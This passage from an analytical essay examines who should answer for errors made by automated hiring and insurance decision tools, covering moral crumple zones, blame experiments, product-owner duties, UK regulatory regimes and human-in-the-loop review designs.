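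Contracts often make responsibility harder to assign. Large providers typically offer non-negotiable terms that disclaim liability for whatever happens through the use of their service and let them change or withdraw it. They can do this because their customers have much less bargaining power. The law can also misplace responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the AI Act that could have made a firm using a system for a new purpose responsible for how the system was trained and tested, which the firm could not influence, and left the developer with no obligations. An applicant could then complain to the firm, but the firm couldn't fix the fault.

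They conclude that each party should be responsible for the part of the chain it controls. A company that only hosts the vendor's website has no influence on the rejection, so it has nothing to answer for. The CV-reader company should answer for the dates it supplies, but it has no say in the cut-off. Someone has to trace the chain to work this out, and EU law partly helps affected people do so. Cobbe and colleagues report that the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed a right to know who received one's personal data. If the organisation doesn't know either, it can name only the categories of recipient, which is much less useful.

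### When the nearest person takes the blame

Sometimes everyone blames the wrong person. In what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant, but a control room indicator showed only that the command to close had been sent, and the operators believed the valve was shut. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over with unreliable readings, and they stalled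 the plane. Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she objects that public attention focused on those mistakes and largely overlooked the design of the controls and of the humans' role.

The recruiter, who has ten seconds for each file, is in a similar position. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, calls this "agency without authority". The log records that a human approved the rejection, but not whether she had any other practical option.

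Montgomery adds that an institution can do the reverse and blame the system. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements, after the chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares. The tribunal disagreed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant is suing the software vendor Workday, which maintains instead that humans, the employers, make the decisions. Montgomery regards these defences as the same tactic and argues that an institution will choose whichever costs it less.

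This account of the incentive is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The two examples come from different companies, and Workday assigns responsibility to its customers, not to a reviewer of its own. A company that attributes a decision to humans may also be right. UnitedHealth Group's claim that only physicians refuse cover could be true even though it is convenient for the company.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adds support for the general worry, quoting Green's warning that human oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm that flawed algorithms do. It also mentions an EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. That exclusion would have rewarded companies for describing a human as "in the loop" without saying what the human did. A practical test follows from Montgomery's argument: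 the organisation can write down who makes each decision before anything goes wrong, then hold itself to that answer when a complaint arrives.

### Who gets the blame for a fatal triage error

*In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments, with 780 participants between them, on how ordinary people assign blame. All participants read about a hospital where an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. The system misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

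In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, with the nurse in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Each party's rating was almost the same whether she was in or on the loop. Taking her out of the loop changed the ratings for all three human parties, by more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and at least 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. The system's rating was about the same in all three versions.

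When patients keep arriving, a nurse who monitors the classifications (on the loop) can miss a bad one more easily than a nurse who has to approve each one (in the loop). If the participants are typical, a hospital that moved a nurse from in the loop to on the loop could reduce her chance of catching an error without reducing the blame she gets for missing it.

The second experiment, with 520 people, repeated the three versions and also varied the quality of the system's design. In the good versions, the system reliably responded to the considerations that the humans in charge would treat as decisive, and at least one human understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. The bad versions violated these conditions. Bad design increased blame for the IT staff and the board but had no detectable effect on blame for the nurse.

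The paper calls the effect on the IT staff and board pronounced, which seems a bit strong, as the design explained only about 2% and 3% of the variation in their ratings. The result for the nurse is more striking, because blaming the board more evidently doesn't lead people to blame her less. Proof of a bad design may therefore not keep a reviewer out of the crumple zone, at least in public opinion. The experiments used one fictional death, and they measure whom people blame, not who deserves it. In some versions the nurse could have stopped the error, and blaming her for not doing so isn't obviously a mistake.

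### How responsible reviewers feel

Reviewers' own sense of responsibility also matters, because a person who feels responsible for a decision may check it more carefully. Research on how AI affects that feeling appears to conflict. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* warns of growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*.

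Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies with about 1,800 participants, all set in a bank. In the first, people imagined processing loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague, then learned that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending. They rated their own share of responsibility from 0 to 100. Those paired with an AI gave themselves 48 on average, compared with 41 for those paired with a colleague. Across the four studies, working with an AI raised the human's share by roughly 7 to 14 points, whether participants were judging themselves or someone else. Whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely misnumbered some files made no significant difference.

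The researchers think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous. In the study that tested this, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. They ruled out the possibility that participants took the blame because the AI threatened their self-worth. But the studies were not preregistered, and no participant had made a real loan. The scale also included only the two team members, so participants could not assign blame to the bank's managers or the software vendor.

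The MIT Sloan Management Review article draws on a study of self-driving cars. The more people trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over in an emergency. Most accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control. The article infers that many users may feel encouraged to leave it to the machine to intervene. This inference is based on what drivers intended to do, not on a direct measure of how responsible they felt.

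The findings are compatible because Nyilasy and colleagues asked people to divide up responsibility after a mistake, while the driving study was about readiness to prevent one. A reviewer could easily trust the tool, check too little, and then sincerely blame herself when the error comes out. Her guilt would come too late to help the affected person. Neither line of research involved observing real reviewers at work, so an organisation shouldn't assume that reviewers who say they feel responsible check carefully.

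### Tracing one rejection

An organisation can look for these failures before launch by imagining one wrongly rejected applicant and working backwards from her rejection email to the click, the cut-off, the score and the data. It should list a person at each step wherever it can, because "the data team" can't reply to a letter. For each party it then asks four questions:

- Could this party have foreseen the error? The standard is whether reasonable effort would have revealed this *kind* of error. Nobody has to have predicted the applicant's own score.
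- Could it have changed the cause, as opposed to rescuing one applicant?
- Did it have a duty to do so, either because someone assigned the job or because any careful organisation would have?
- Can the applicant reach it and get an answer without going to court?

For the woman with the two-year career gap, after the update to the CV reader, the answers might look like this:

| Party | Foresee the error? | Change the cause? | Duty? | Within her reach? |
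|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter who clicked "reject" | No, she sees one score at a time without reasons | No, she can only overturn single rejections | Yes, to check files, at ten seconds each | Barely, the email gives no name |
| Head of recruitment | Yes, by comparing applicants with and without gaps | Partly, she can move the cut-off or switch the tool off | Yes, though nobody wrote it down | Only if the applicant guesses whom to ask |
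| Vendor's product manager | Yes, by repeating the paired test after each update | Yes | Yes, but the vendor acknowledges duties only to its customers | No, she has never heard of the vendor |
| CV-reader company | Partly, it can check its dates but can't see their use | Partly, it controls the dates but not the penalty | Yes, to supply accurate dates | No |
| Employer's chief executive | Yes, if she had asked for the figures | Yes, through the budget and the contract | Yes, for how the company treats applicants | By letter, perhaps without a reply |

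No party has a clear yes in all four columns, which is why the parties kept passing the applicant's question to one another. The recruiter's row fits the pattern of a moral crumple zone, a duty without the knowledge or power to carry it out. The vendor's product manager could have found and fixed the fault, but the applicant can't reach that person. Reaching a responsible party can be very hard, as the plaintiffs in the Lokken case found. The two "partly" entries in the third column show the many-hands problem. If everyone had tested properly and every entry in the second column were still "no", the error would be blameless, and only the last column would matter to the applicant.

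The organisation should then change some of the answers. It could show the recruiter the reasons for each score and give her time to read them. The contract could require the vendor to announce updates, repeat the paired test and investigate complaints that the employer passes on. The head of recruitment's written job description could include comparing outcomes by career gap, and her name could appear on the rejection email. If the organisation can't give a party the means to carry out a duty, it should move the duty to someone who has them, and this arguably has to be the product owner.

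## The argument that the product owner must hold it

The head of recruitment at the invented employer could have found the career-gap penalty and switched the tool off, but nobody had told her that either was her job. A popular remedy is to assign that job in writing to the product owner. Kavanagh argues in *Responsible AI Needs an Owner* that an organisation that can't name the owners of a system's decisions, data, logs and exceptions has only learned to sound responsible. A stronger claim is that the product owner must take responsibility for the people a system affects, because otherwise nobody will.

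### The argument in six steps

1. When an automated decision goes against someone, a human must answer to that person for it.
2. To do this properly, the human must be able to find errors, correct them and change whatever caused them.
3. The reviewer can't do this. She sees single cases and has no say over the cut-off, her workload or the appeal process.
4. The affected person can't do it either, because she has no access to the system.
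5. The product owner sets the cut-off, the workload and the appeal process, or can change them.
6. A duty that nobody in particular holds will lapse.

So the product owner must hold the duty, or nobody will carry it out.

Steps 3 and 4 rule out only two candidates. A chief executive, a compliance department and a regulator remain, so step 5 has to show that the product owner is better placed than they are. *The Rise of the AI Product Owner* (Hossain, 2025), an insider's description of the job in healthcare software, supports this claim. Product owners decide which features come first, balance commercial measures against clinical ones, and answer for how a tool fits into clinical work. A chief executive rarely knows about these choices, despite having the power to overrule them, and a compliance department that may know about them usually can't change them.

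Step 5 isn't true in every case. In the Lokken case, naviHealth designed the tool, somebody allegedly set staff a 1% target, and federal Medicare rules govern much of the appeal process. There may be no single person who controls the design, the target and the appeal process.

People defend the conclusion on three grounds: control and knowledge create a duty, duties belong with whoever can most easily prevent harm, and nobody else will act. These grounds don't all support the same conclusion.

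### Control and knowledge

The head of recruitment should check the rejected applications, because she chose the cut-off that rejects 600 suitable people and she can look at all the rejections together. Applicants can't see each other's files, and the recruiter sees only one file at a time.

The head of recruitment has a duty because she controls the tool and because, for her employer's benefit, she created a risk for people who had no say in it. Control alone wouldn't give her that duty. The company that supplies the employer's electricity could also stop the tool, and nobody thinks it owes the applicants an explanation.

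Knowledge is a harder ground to apply. If the product owner had to fix only the errors she knew about, she would be safest never comparing applicants with and without career gaps. Her duty must therefore include finding the errors that a reasonable effort would reveal. This ground supports a duty to act in advance and to answer afterwards, but it doesn't support blaming her for every error.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

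The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. He was writing about liability, but the same reasoning can help allocate work.

Suppose the career-gap penalty accounts for 150 of the 600 wrongly rejected applicants. Running the paired test and getting the vendor to remove the penalty might take 80 hours, or about half an hour for each applicant saved. If a recruiter instead spent ten minutes on each of the 8,000 rejected files and caught 80% of the mistakes, she would save 480 people in 1,333 hours, or nearly three hours each, and would have to do it again next year. When errors share a cause, the product owner can therefore correct them in less time per applicant than a recruiter can.

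The other 450 may have nothing in common. The woman who spent her two-year gap running her dead brother's business could explain it in one sentence if the form had a box for it. For errors like hers, the person who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost is arguably the applicant herself, helped by a reviewer who reads what she wrote. The product owner has to add the box and give the reviewer time to read the answer. Calabresi's principle therefore gives the product owner a large share of the work but not all of it. It also gives no reason to make the product owner pay compensation personally, since the employer profits from the tool and can much better afford to pay.

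### A model of everyone waiting for someone else

The claim that nobody else will act makes the argument urgent. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) provides a way to test that claim. It analyses a game in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for the whole group, but everybody would prefer somebody else to volunteer.

Each person gains *b* if anyone acts, and anyone who acts loses *c*, where *c* is smaller than *b*. Suppose *n* people choose at the same moment, without talking, and all act with the same probability. This can be stable only if acting and waiting are equally attractive. Acting brings *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting brings *b*, unless all the other *n* − 1 people wait too, in which case it brings nothing. The two are equal when the chance that all the others wait is *c*/*b*. Each person therefore waits with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that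 nobody acts is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If acting costs a quarter of what it brings each person, the results are:

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 25% |

Five parties, from the recruiter to the chief executive, were involved in the career-gap penalty. If they behaved like the players in this model, there would be an 18% chance that none of them looked into it. That chance is higher than with two people, but somebody would still look into it more than four times out of five, so "nobody will" is an exaggeration even under the model's assumptions.

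The model also assumes that every player knows about the problem, faces the same cost and gains the same benefit. The last assumption is far from true here, because the applicant, who isn't one of the players, gets nearly all the benefit of a correction. If the recruiter's cost of fixing the penalty is greater than her benefit, she will do best to wait whatever the others do, and so will everyone in her position. Then nobody acts, whatever the size of the group, so giving the job to one person isn't enough by itself.

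What changes the result is a consequence for neglecting the job. Suppose one person holds the duty, she loses *s* if somebody discovers that she neglected it, and the chance of discovery is *q*. She does better by acting whenever *b* + *qs* is greater than *c*. If investigating the penalty costs the head of recruitment five days of work, brings her the equivalent of one day in fewer complaints, and puts a bonus worth 20 days' pay at risk, *q* has to be above 20%. Somebody must therefore check whether she is doing the job, and find out at least one time in five if she isn't. (Plenty of people do their duty without such a calculation, but the applicant can't count on getting one of them.)

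### How real people behave

Experiments only partly support the model. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which one participant could steal 50 units from each of the others. Any victim could pay 25 units to get everybody's money back. Each victim paid 47% of the time when there were two victims and 24% of the time when there were five. So individuals did leave paying to others, but the larger groups recovered their money no less often than the pairs, because they had more people who might pay.

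In another version, acting cost one victim 25 units and the others 35. The victim with the lower cost acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% of the time in groups of five, and the others almost always left it to that person. The visible difference in cost was enough, even though nobody had been assigned to act. This supports the idea that people will expect the product owner to act if they can see that she can do so most easily. But naming an owner may also encourage everyone else to stop looking for problems.

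Other studies weaken the model further. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of between three and about 100 people and found that willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as groups grew. *Group Behavior*, a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, describes an analysis of security-camera footage of 219 street disputes in England, the Netherlands and South Africa. Bystanders intervened in almost every case, and intervention was more likely when more of them were present. But a street fight is easy to notice, while an employer cannot see which applicants were wrongly rejected.

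The most relevant evidence is about people who have accepted a duty beforehand. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, staged the theft of a radio from a blanket on a New York beach, and of a suitcase in cafeterias. On the beach, people who had agreed to watch the owner's things were more likely to notice the theft, and those who noticed were more likely to stop it. The effect on noticing matters most for automated decisions, because their errors are hard to see. But these people had made a promise to the victim in person that lasted a few minutes, whereas a head of recruitment makes a promise to her employer that concerns strangers and lasts for years.

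This suggests that an affected person can't rely on volunteers when the error is invisible and the people who could fix it have nothing to gain, though it doesn't prove that nobody will act unless the product owner does.

### The UK regulator's division of roles

Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, partly supports the argument. *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* makes the product manager responsible throughout an AI system's life. The product manager defines what the system must do and how the organisation should manage it, including its potential impacts on affected individuals. She is also responsible for maintaining and improving the system, and for making sure that the organisation acquires and retires it lawfully.

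Under the guidance, the product manager shares this responsibility with others. Senior management has overall responsibility for making sure that the system is appropriately explainable to the person who receives the decision. The "data controller", here the deployer, has primary responsibility for using a system that can produce such an explanation, even if it bought the system from somebody else. Senior managers and compliance staff should expect assurances from the product manager, and compliance staff may deal with complainants themselves.

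This guidance is about explaining decisions, so its statements about senior management and the deployer don't settle who is responsible for the error rate or the appeal process. It is also under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. For now it supports giving the product manager a continuing duty towards affected people, but it doesn't support having her hold that duty instead of her superiors or her employer.

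### A product owner paid to ship

Many people would regard the product owner as the worst choice, because her promotion depends on releasing the product and processing more cases. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of support for this worry in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles about using generative AI responsibly. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. Only 30% of those surveyed reported testing for bias, and 25% reported auditing their AI tools.

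These are people's own accounts of generative AI, not observations of hiring or insurance systems. Only about half of respondents were product managers, and Google funded the research. Still, there is little reason to think people would understate their own good conduct.

Moving the duty elsewhere wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. The head of recruitment would still set the cut-off with her vacancies in mind. A compliance officer with no vacancies to fill might judge the tool more fairly but couldn't change it. It would be better to change what the product owner gains from carrying out the duty, and to have somebody else check that she has done so.

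Smith and colleagues offer some evidence that the organisation's behaviour matters. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, or the organisation had policies on it, respondents were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey. Clear incentives were linked particularly to bias tests and audits, which need money and other people's help. The headline claim that some practices were "up to fourteen times more likely" is based on an odds ratio. If 5% of respondents without a policy at work ran adversarial tests, an odds ratio of 14 would mean that about 42% of those with one did, or about 8.5 times as many. The survey also can't show that the policies caused the tests, because careful organisations may do both.

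### Responsibility without authority

Another objection is that the product owner has less power than the argument supposes. Engineers and designers tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether something ships. The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as guardrails, who uphold standards set by people above them. If the engineer thinks that the product manager decides, and the product manager thinks that her boss decides, the duty can pass upwards until no one holds it. Blaming a product manager who asked for a bias test and didn't get the money would just make her, instead of the recruiter, the moral crumple zone.

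Smith and colleagues expressly reject the conclusion that product managers should have less responsibility. They want employers to provide the conditions product managers need to exercise that responsibility. That seems right when employers are willing to do this, but some won't be.

A stronger reply is that the argument is about a function, not a job title. If a product manager can't change the system's settings or stop it, the organisation has named the wrong person and should look further up until it finds the one who can. Frimpong (2025) proposes a similar role in *Artificial Intelligence on Trial*, an article that hasn't been peer reviewed. This "ultimate AI accountability owner" has formal authority to approve and oversee a system, but need not have developed or deployed it.

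Requests for money need the same treatment. If the head of recruitment asks for money for a test and the finance director refuses, the finance director should put the refusal in writing under their own name, and from then on has to answer for the lack of a test.

### Duties that others cannot hand over

A physician who signs a refusal of care has a duty to use her own judgment about that patient, and so does the patient's own doctor. An employer has a duty to consider its applicants fairly, and appointing someone to take responsibility for this doesn't remove that duty. If making the product owner responsible relieved all of them of their duties, the people affected by the decisions would probably be worse off.

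But two people can each be fully responsible for preventing the same harm, as both parents are for a child near a pond. The medical director must review each patient's case properly. The product owner must make sure she has the file, the time and the freedom to disagree with the tool. If the director has an hour for each refusal and approves them without reading them, the failure is hers. If she has only two minutes for each, whoever set that limit has also failed.

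This answers the objection in theory, but the Zurich experiment gives reason for caution in practice. When one person clearly had the least to lose by acting, the others stood back. The document that names the product owner should therefore also list what everyone else must still do, starting with reporting anything odd.

### The organisation as the proper bearer

Perhaps no individual should hold the responsibility. The Executable Company's *Responsibility Before Automation*, a practitioner's essay, argues that calling one employee "accountable" doesn't make a chain of decisions responsible. Organisations make commitments, allocate money, hear appeals, preserve evidence and pay compensation, and no employee can do all this for them. Organisations also outlast their employees, which matters to someone whose complaint takes three years to resolve.

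The law may be moving the same way. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, says that holding companies liable for harm to outsiders has traditionally depended on finding a human who did wrong and attributing the wrong to the company. In Canada and the UK, this is the only way to do it apart from strict liability, and it is harder when the immediate cause of the harm is a system whose behaviour nobody foresaw. Petrin prefers to ask whether the enterprise as a whole fell short of an objective standard of care. In the long run he expects accountability to centre on the company, with managers' personal fault mattering little. He doesn't think the present law is failing, though, because he considers cases in which AI causes harm and nobody is accountable "likely rare". In his view, the harm usually results from some corporate failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision.

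This objection holds for liability. The rejected applicant should be able to claim against the employer without first working out which of its staff made the mistake, and the head of recruitment shouldn't have to pay the damages herself.

It is less convincing for the daily work. An organisation can say it is responsible even when no one in it has read the letter. A company can act only through people, so a duty that belongs to the company in general will fall to whoever volunteers. The organisation carries its responsibility by naming a person, and it stays responsible if it names someone unsuitable. Until the law changes in the direction Petrin expects, a written duty may even help claimants by giving them a particular act or omission to point to.

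### When there are two product owners

The vendor's product manager can remove the career-gap penalty but has never heard of the applicant. The employer's head of recruitment sent the rejection email but can't edit the model. An argument that simply sends the duty to "the product owner" leaves room for each of them to assume it means the other. Frimpong's single owner for the whole life of a system doesn't help much here, because nobody at the employer can give orders to the vendor's engineers. (A corporate group that owns both the provider and the deployer, like Lokken's insurer, has no such excuse.)

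It makes sense for the deployer's product owner to answer to the affected person. She decided to use the tool on applicants, she holds their files, and she is the person they can find. The ICO's guidance also supports this, since the deployer keeps the primary duty even when it buys the system from someone else. The vendor's product owner should in turn have to answer to her and fix what only the vendor can fix.

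This arrangement depends on a contract that a small employer may not be able to negotiate. If the vendor won't test for the penalty or disclose updates, the head of recruitment's only remaining power is to stop using the tool. If she keeps using it, she remains answerable, because she is accepting a risk for the applicants that she can't examine.

### The version that survives

The claim that the product owner alone must take responsibility, or else nobody will, is too strong. Other people sometimes act, many of them have duties of their own, and the organisation should pay for the harm.

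A narrower version of the argument holds up well. The deployer owes the affected person an answer and a remedy. To provide them, it must give one named person the duty to look for errors, correct them and stop the system if necessary. This should be the person who actually controls how the system works. The vendor must do the same for the parts that only it can change. The duty is fair and likely to work only if that person has the means to carry it out and somebody checks their work. This version rests mostly on the arguments from control and cost. The prediction that nobody else will act is only a further reason to assign the duty explicitly.

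### Two regimes that name a person

England's National Health Service (NHS) already requires something similar for its software. Two standards cover clinical risk, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Manufacturers must have a *clinical safety officer* throughout development, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. These officers are clinicians. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says their work may include running hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that a risk has been dealt with, and reviewing the hazard log.

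The officer is more an independent check on the product owner than a product owner. This division of labour is sensible, but the NHS hasn't assigned enough people to it. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release from August 2026, reports on research into 14,848 digital technologies in NHS organisations. About 70% lacked documented safety assurance, and only 17% had full assurance. The 211 organisations that replied had on average one full-time officer each for roughly 70 technologies, and their comments suggested that even this overstated the time available. Officers typically did the work on top of another job. In 11 organisations it was part of a senior leader's role, which gave the task to the people with the least time for it.

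The standards are also less binding than their mandatory wording suggests. Health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a power to require compliance, in force from July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. A consultation on both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

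Financial firms in the UK work under a stricter system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It covers people who perform senior manager functions, such as directors and partners, according to *FCA revisions to the SMCR regime* by the law firm Goodwin Procter. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and larger firms also keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, regulators can penalise a senior manager personally if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The reasonable steps test allows for errors that were nobody's fault.

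The regulators are now trimming the regime but keeping it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *PS26/6* (2026) changes the rules on statements of responsibilities, maps and prescribed responsibilities, among other things. Most of the changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects to consult on a second phase later this year. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority notes in *PS12/26* (2026) that firms wanted a simpler regime "without undermining its benefits". This suggests that the industry can accept named responsibility, but it doesn't show that customers get better decisions.

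A product owner at a UK bank would usually be too junior to count as a senior manager. The regime makes her superior answerable for the area she works in, which gives that superior a personal reason to read her reports. The senior manager has power and faces sanctions, but may never look at a case. The clinical safety officer has the expertise to do so but often lacks the time. An organisation that decides for itself who is responsible can try to combine the strengths of both roles.

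### A written assignment

The assignment should be short enough for the people it names to remember. For the invented employer, it might contain the following entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | The head of recruitment looks for errors affecting everyone the tool scores, corrects them, and answers applicants who write in |
| Power to stop | She can move the cut-off or switch the tool off the same day, without permission |
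| Fallback | While the tool is off, recruiters read applications by hand and vacancies stay open longer |
| Budget | Money for a paired test after every update, a yearly sample of rejected files, and the extra recruiters in the fallback |
| Reporting line | She reports error figures to the chief executive every quarter, and anyone who refuses her a request does so in writing |
| Independent check | An auditor outside recruitment, whose pay doesn't depend on hiring, draws a separate sample from the rejection pile |
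| Duties others keep | Recruiters read each file and report patterns, the vendor announces updates and investigates complaints, and the employer pays compensation |
| Closing a case | A complaint stays open until the applicant has an answer and any correction has taken effect |
| Successor | The duty belongs to the post. A named deputy covers absences, and a new head receives all open complaints |

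Whoever can stop the tool also needs a fallback. Without another way to handle 10,000 applications, switching the tool off would stop all hiring, and the head of recruitment would hesitate too long. In insurance, payment should continue while the tool is off. Restarting can reasonably be harder than stopping, so the employer might require the auditor's agreement first.

The independent check raises the chance of discovering neglect, and the auditor can't provide it by reading a report that the head of recruitment wrote. Her pay also has to reflect the duty, because a bonus that depends only on how fast she fills vacancies will undo most of what the table sets out.

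The employer should also decide in advance what happens if the post falls vacant and the deputy leaves too. One workable rule is to switch the tool off after 30 days without a named holder, which gives the employer a reason to fill the post.

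## Deciding where a human must decide

The head of recruitment now has her duty in writing, but her recruiters still can't read 10,000 applications properly. She has to choose which applications a person looks at, and when. An insurer has to make the same choice about claims.

A human can decide every case, review only the adverse decisions, review only the cases the tool is unsure about, check a sample afterwards, or do nothing until somebody appeals. The law rules out some of these options for some decisions, and an organisation can combine those that remain.

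### What each arrangement can reach

The table applies each option to the invented employer, at ten minutes per file. Two rows need extra assumptions. For the uncertain cases, a recruiter reads the 1,000 applications on either side of the cut-off, which include 250 of the wrong rejections and 300 of the unsuitable applicants whom the tool let through. For appeals, as before, half of the suitable rejected applicants and a tenth of the unsuitable ones appeal.

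| Arrangement | Files read | Hours | Wrong rejections in reach (of 600) | Wrongly let through, in reach (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides every case | 10,000 | 1,667 | 600 | 600 |
| Human reviews rejections only | 8,000 | 1,333 | 600 | 0 |
| Human reviews uncertain cases | 2,000 | 333 | 250 | 300 |
| Human samples rejections afterwards | 400 | 67 | 30 | 0 |
| No human until appeal | 1,040 | 173 | 300 | 0 |

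"In reach" only means that somebody opens the file. Whether she then spots the mistake is another matter, and reviewers often don't.

Having a human decide every case costs the most and takes the longest, and the delay harms patients waiting for treatment. A person sees every case that contains a mistake, but human review can't supply a fact missing from the file, and a recruiter who reads one file at a time will probably still miss that the system penalizes career gaps. This approach suits decisions that are few, serious and hard to undo, or that need a judgment a score can't capture, such as whether a frail patient is safe at home.

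Reviewing only rejections saves the employer just a fifth of that time, because its tool rejects most people. Medicare Advantage plans, by contrast, approve about 92% of requests for advance approval, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, so a physician who reads only the refusals reads about 8% of the files. Reviewing only refusals suits decisions where refusals are rare and a wrong refusal does much more damage than a wrong approval.

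Having a person review only the cases the tool is uncertain about takes even less staff time, and it works well for applicants who just miss the cut-off. It fails when the tool is confident but wrong. The career-gap penalty may push an excellent applicant so far below the cut-off that nobody opens her file, so larger penalties are harder to detect. An organisation should use this arrangement only if somebody has checked the tool's confidence against known outcomes, including for people with career gaps.

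Checking a sample of decisions afterwards mainly measures errors. Among 400 randomly chosen rejections, the recruiter would expect to find 30 wrong ones. Allowing for chance, she could then estimate that the whole pile contains between 400 and 800 wrong rejections. Seven or eight of the 30 would be career-gap cases, which might be enough to make her suspicious. But the other 570 people would stay wrongly rejected unless the employer reopened their applications. On its own, sampling suits small decisions that are easy to reverse, and adding it to any other arrangement takes little work.

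Waiting for appeals looks efficient in the table because applicants select the cases for review. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that the remedy can be slow. If only 12% of the suitable applicants appealed, the rate for Medicare Advantage refusals, reviewers would see 72 wrong rejections instead of 300. Relying on appeals is acceptable where people can see the mistake themselves and waiting would do them little harm, as with a refused parking permit.

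### What the human's answer can change

Designers have to decide what the human's answer can change, as well as when to ask for it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies set-ups on this basis. It borrows from the theory of computation the idea of an *oracle machine*, a program that at certain points puts a question to an outside source, here a person, and continues with the answer. A question is *real* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, not counting the power to halt the program.

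In *trivial monitoring*, the person answers no real questions and can only let the program finish or stop it. In *endpoint action*, the person answers exactly one, at the end, and that answer is the result. In *involved interaction*, the person can answer any number of real questions, and the program can do more work between them. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or refuse, that is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes to choose from, that is endpoint action, and if the driver answers questions while the planner works out the trip, that is involved interaction.

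The distinction shows that some review is less effective than it looks. If the recruiter can only "confirm" or "hold" a file, and held files go back to the tool and get the same score again, she could read all 8,000 files carefully and still be unable to get anyone an interview.

Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because each question shows what the program is doing at that point. They also find that it makes responsibility harder to assign, because the result comes from a long exchange. Endpoint action therefore has some advantage for an affected person who wants one named person to answer for the decision.

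The power to stop an automated decision is still useful, because someone may recognise a mistake without being able to do the whole task. A physiotherapist can see that a patient can't manage his stairs, even if she couldn't have estimated his length of stay. The organisation then has to decide what happens after she stops the decision, because her intervention doesn't help the patient if payment ends while his case is pending.

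### Why reviewing refusals leaves approvals alone

Suppose an insurer's tool handles 10,000 requests and approves 9,200. A physician reads the 800 refusals and can overturn any of them. She never sees the approvals, so every correction she makes favours a patient, and any mistaken approvals stand.

Requiring a human to decide refusals but not approvals is usually right, because a wrong refusal can prevent a patient from recovering, while a wrong approval costs each member very little. The patient also has a reason to complain about a wrong refusal. Hardly anyone appeals against getting what they asked for, so nobody outside the insurer is likely to report a wrong approval, but the insurer has its own financial reasons to look for them.

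But some approvals injure people. A patient may, for example, undergo surgery for an implant that does not help her. Where this can happen, a clinician should also review a sample of approvals, checking for harm to the patient as well as cost.

The organisation also has to define what counts as a refusal. A tool can approve 14 days of care when 20 were requested. An insurer can delay an answer or *downcode* a claim, which means paying it as though the doctor had provided a cheaper service. If reviewers see only outright refusals, they will miss all of these. In Lokken's case, the estimate may also have influenced when a physician looked at his file, and a rule about who signs refusals would not cover that.

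### Excluded without a refusal

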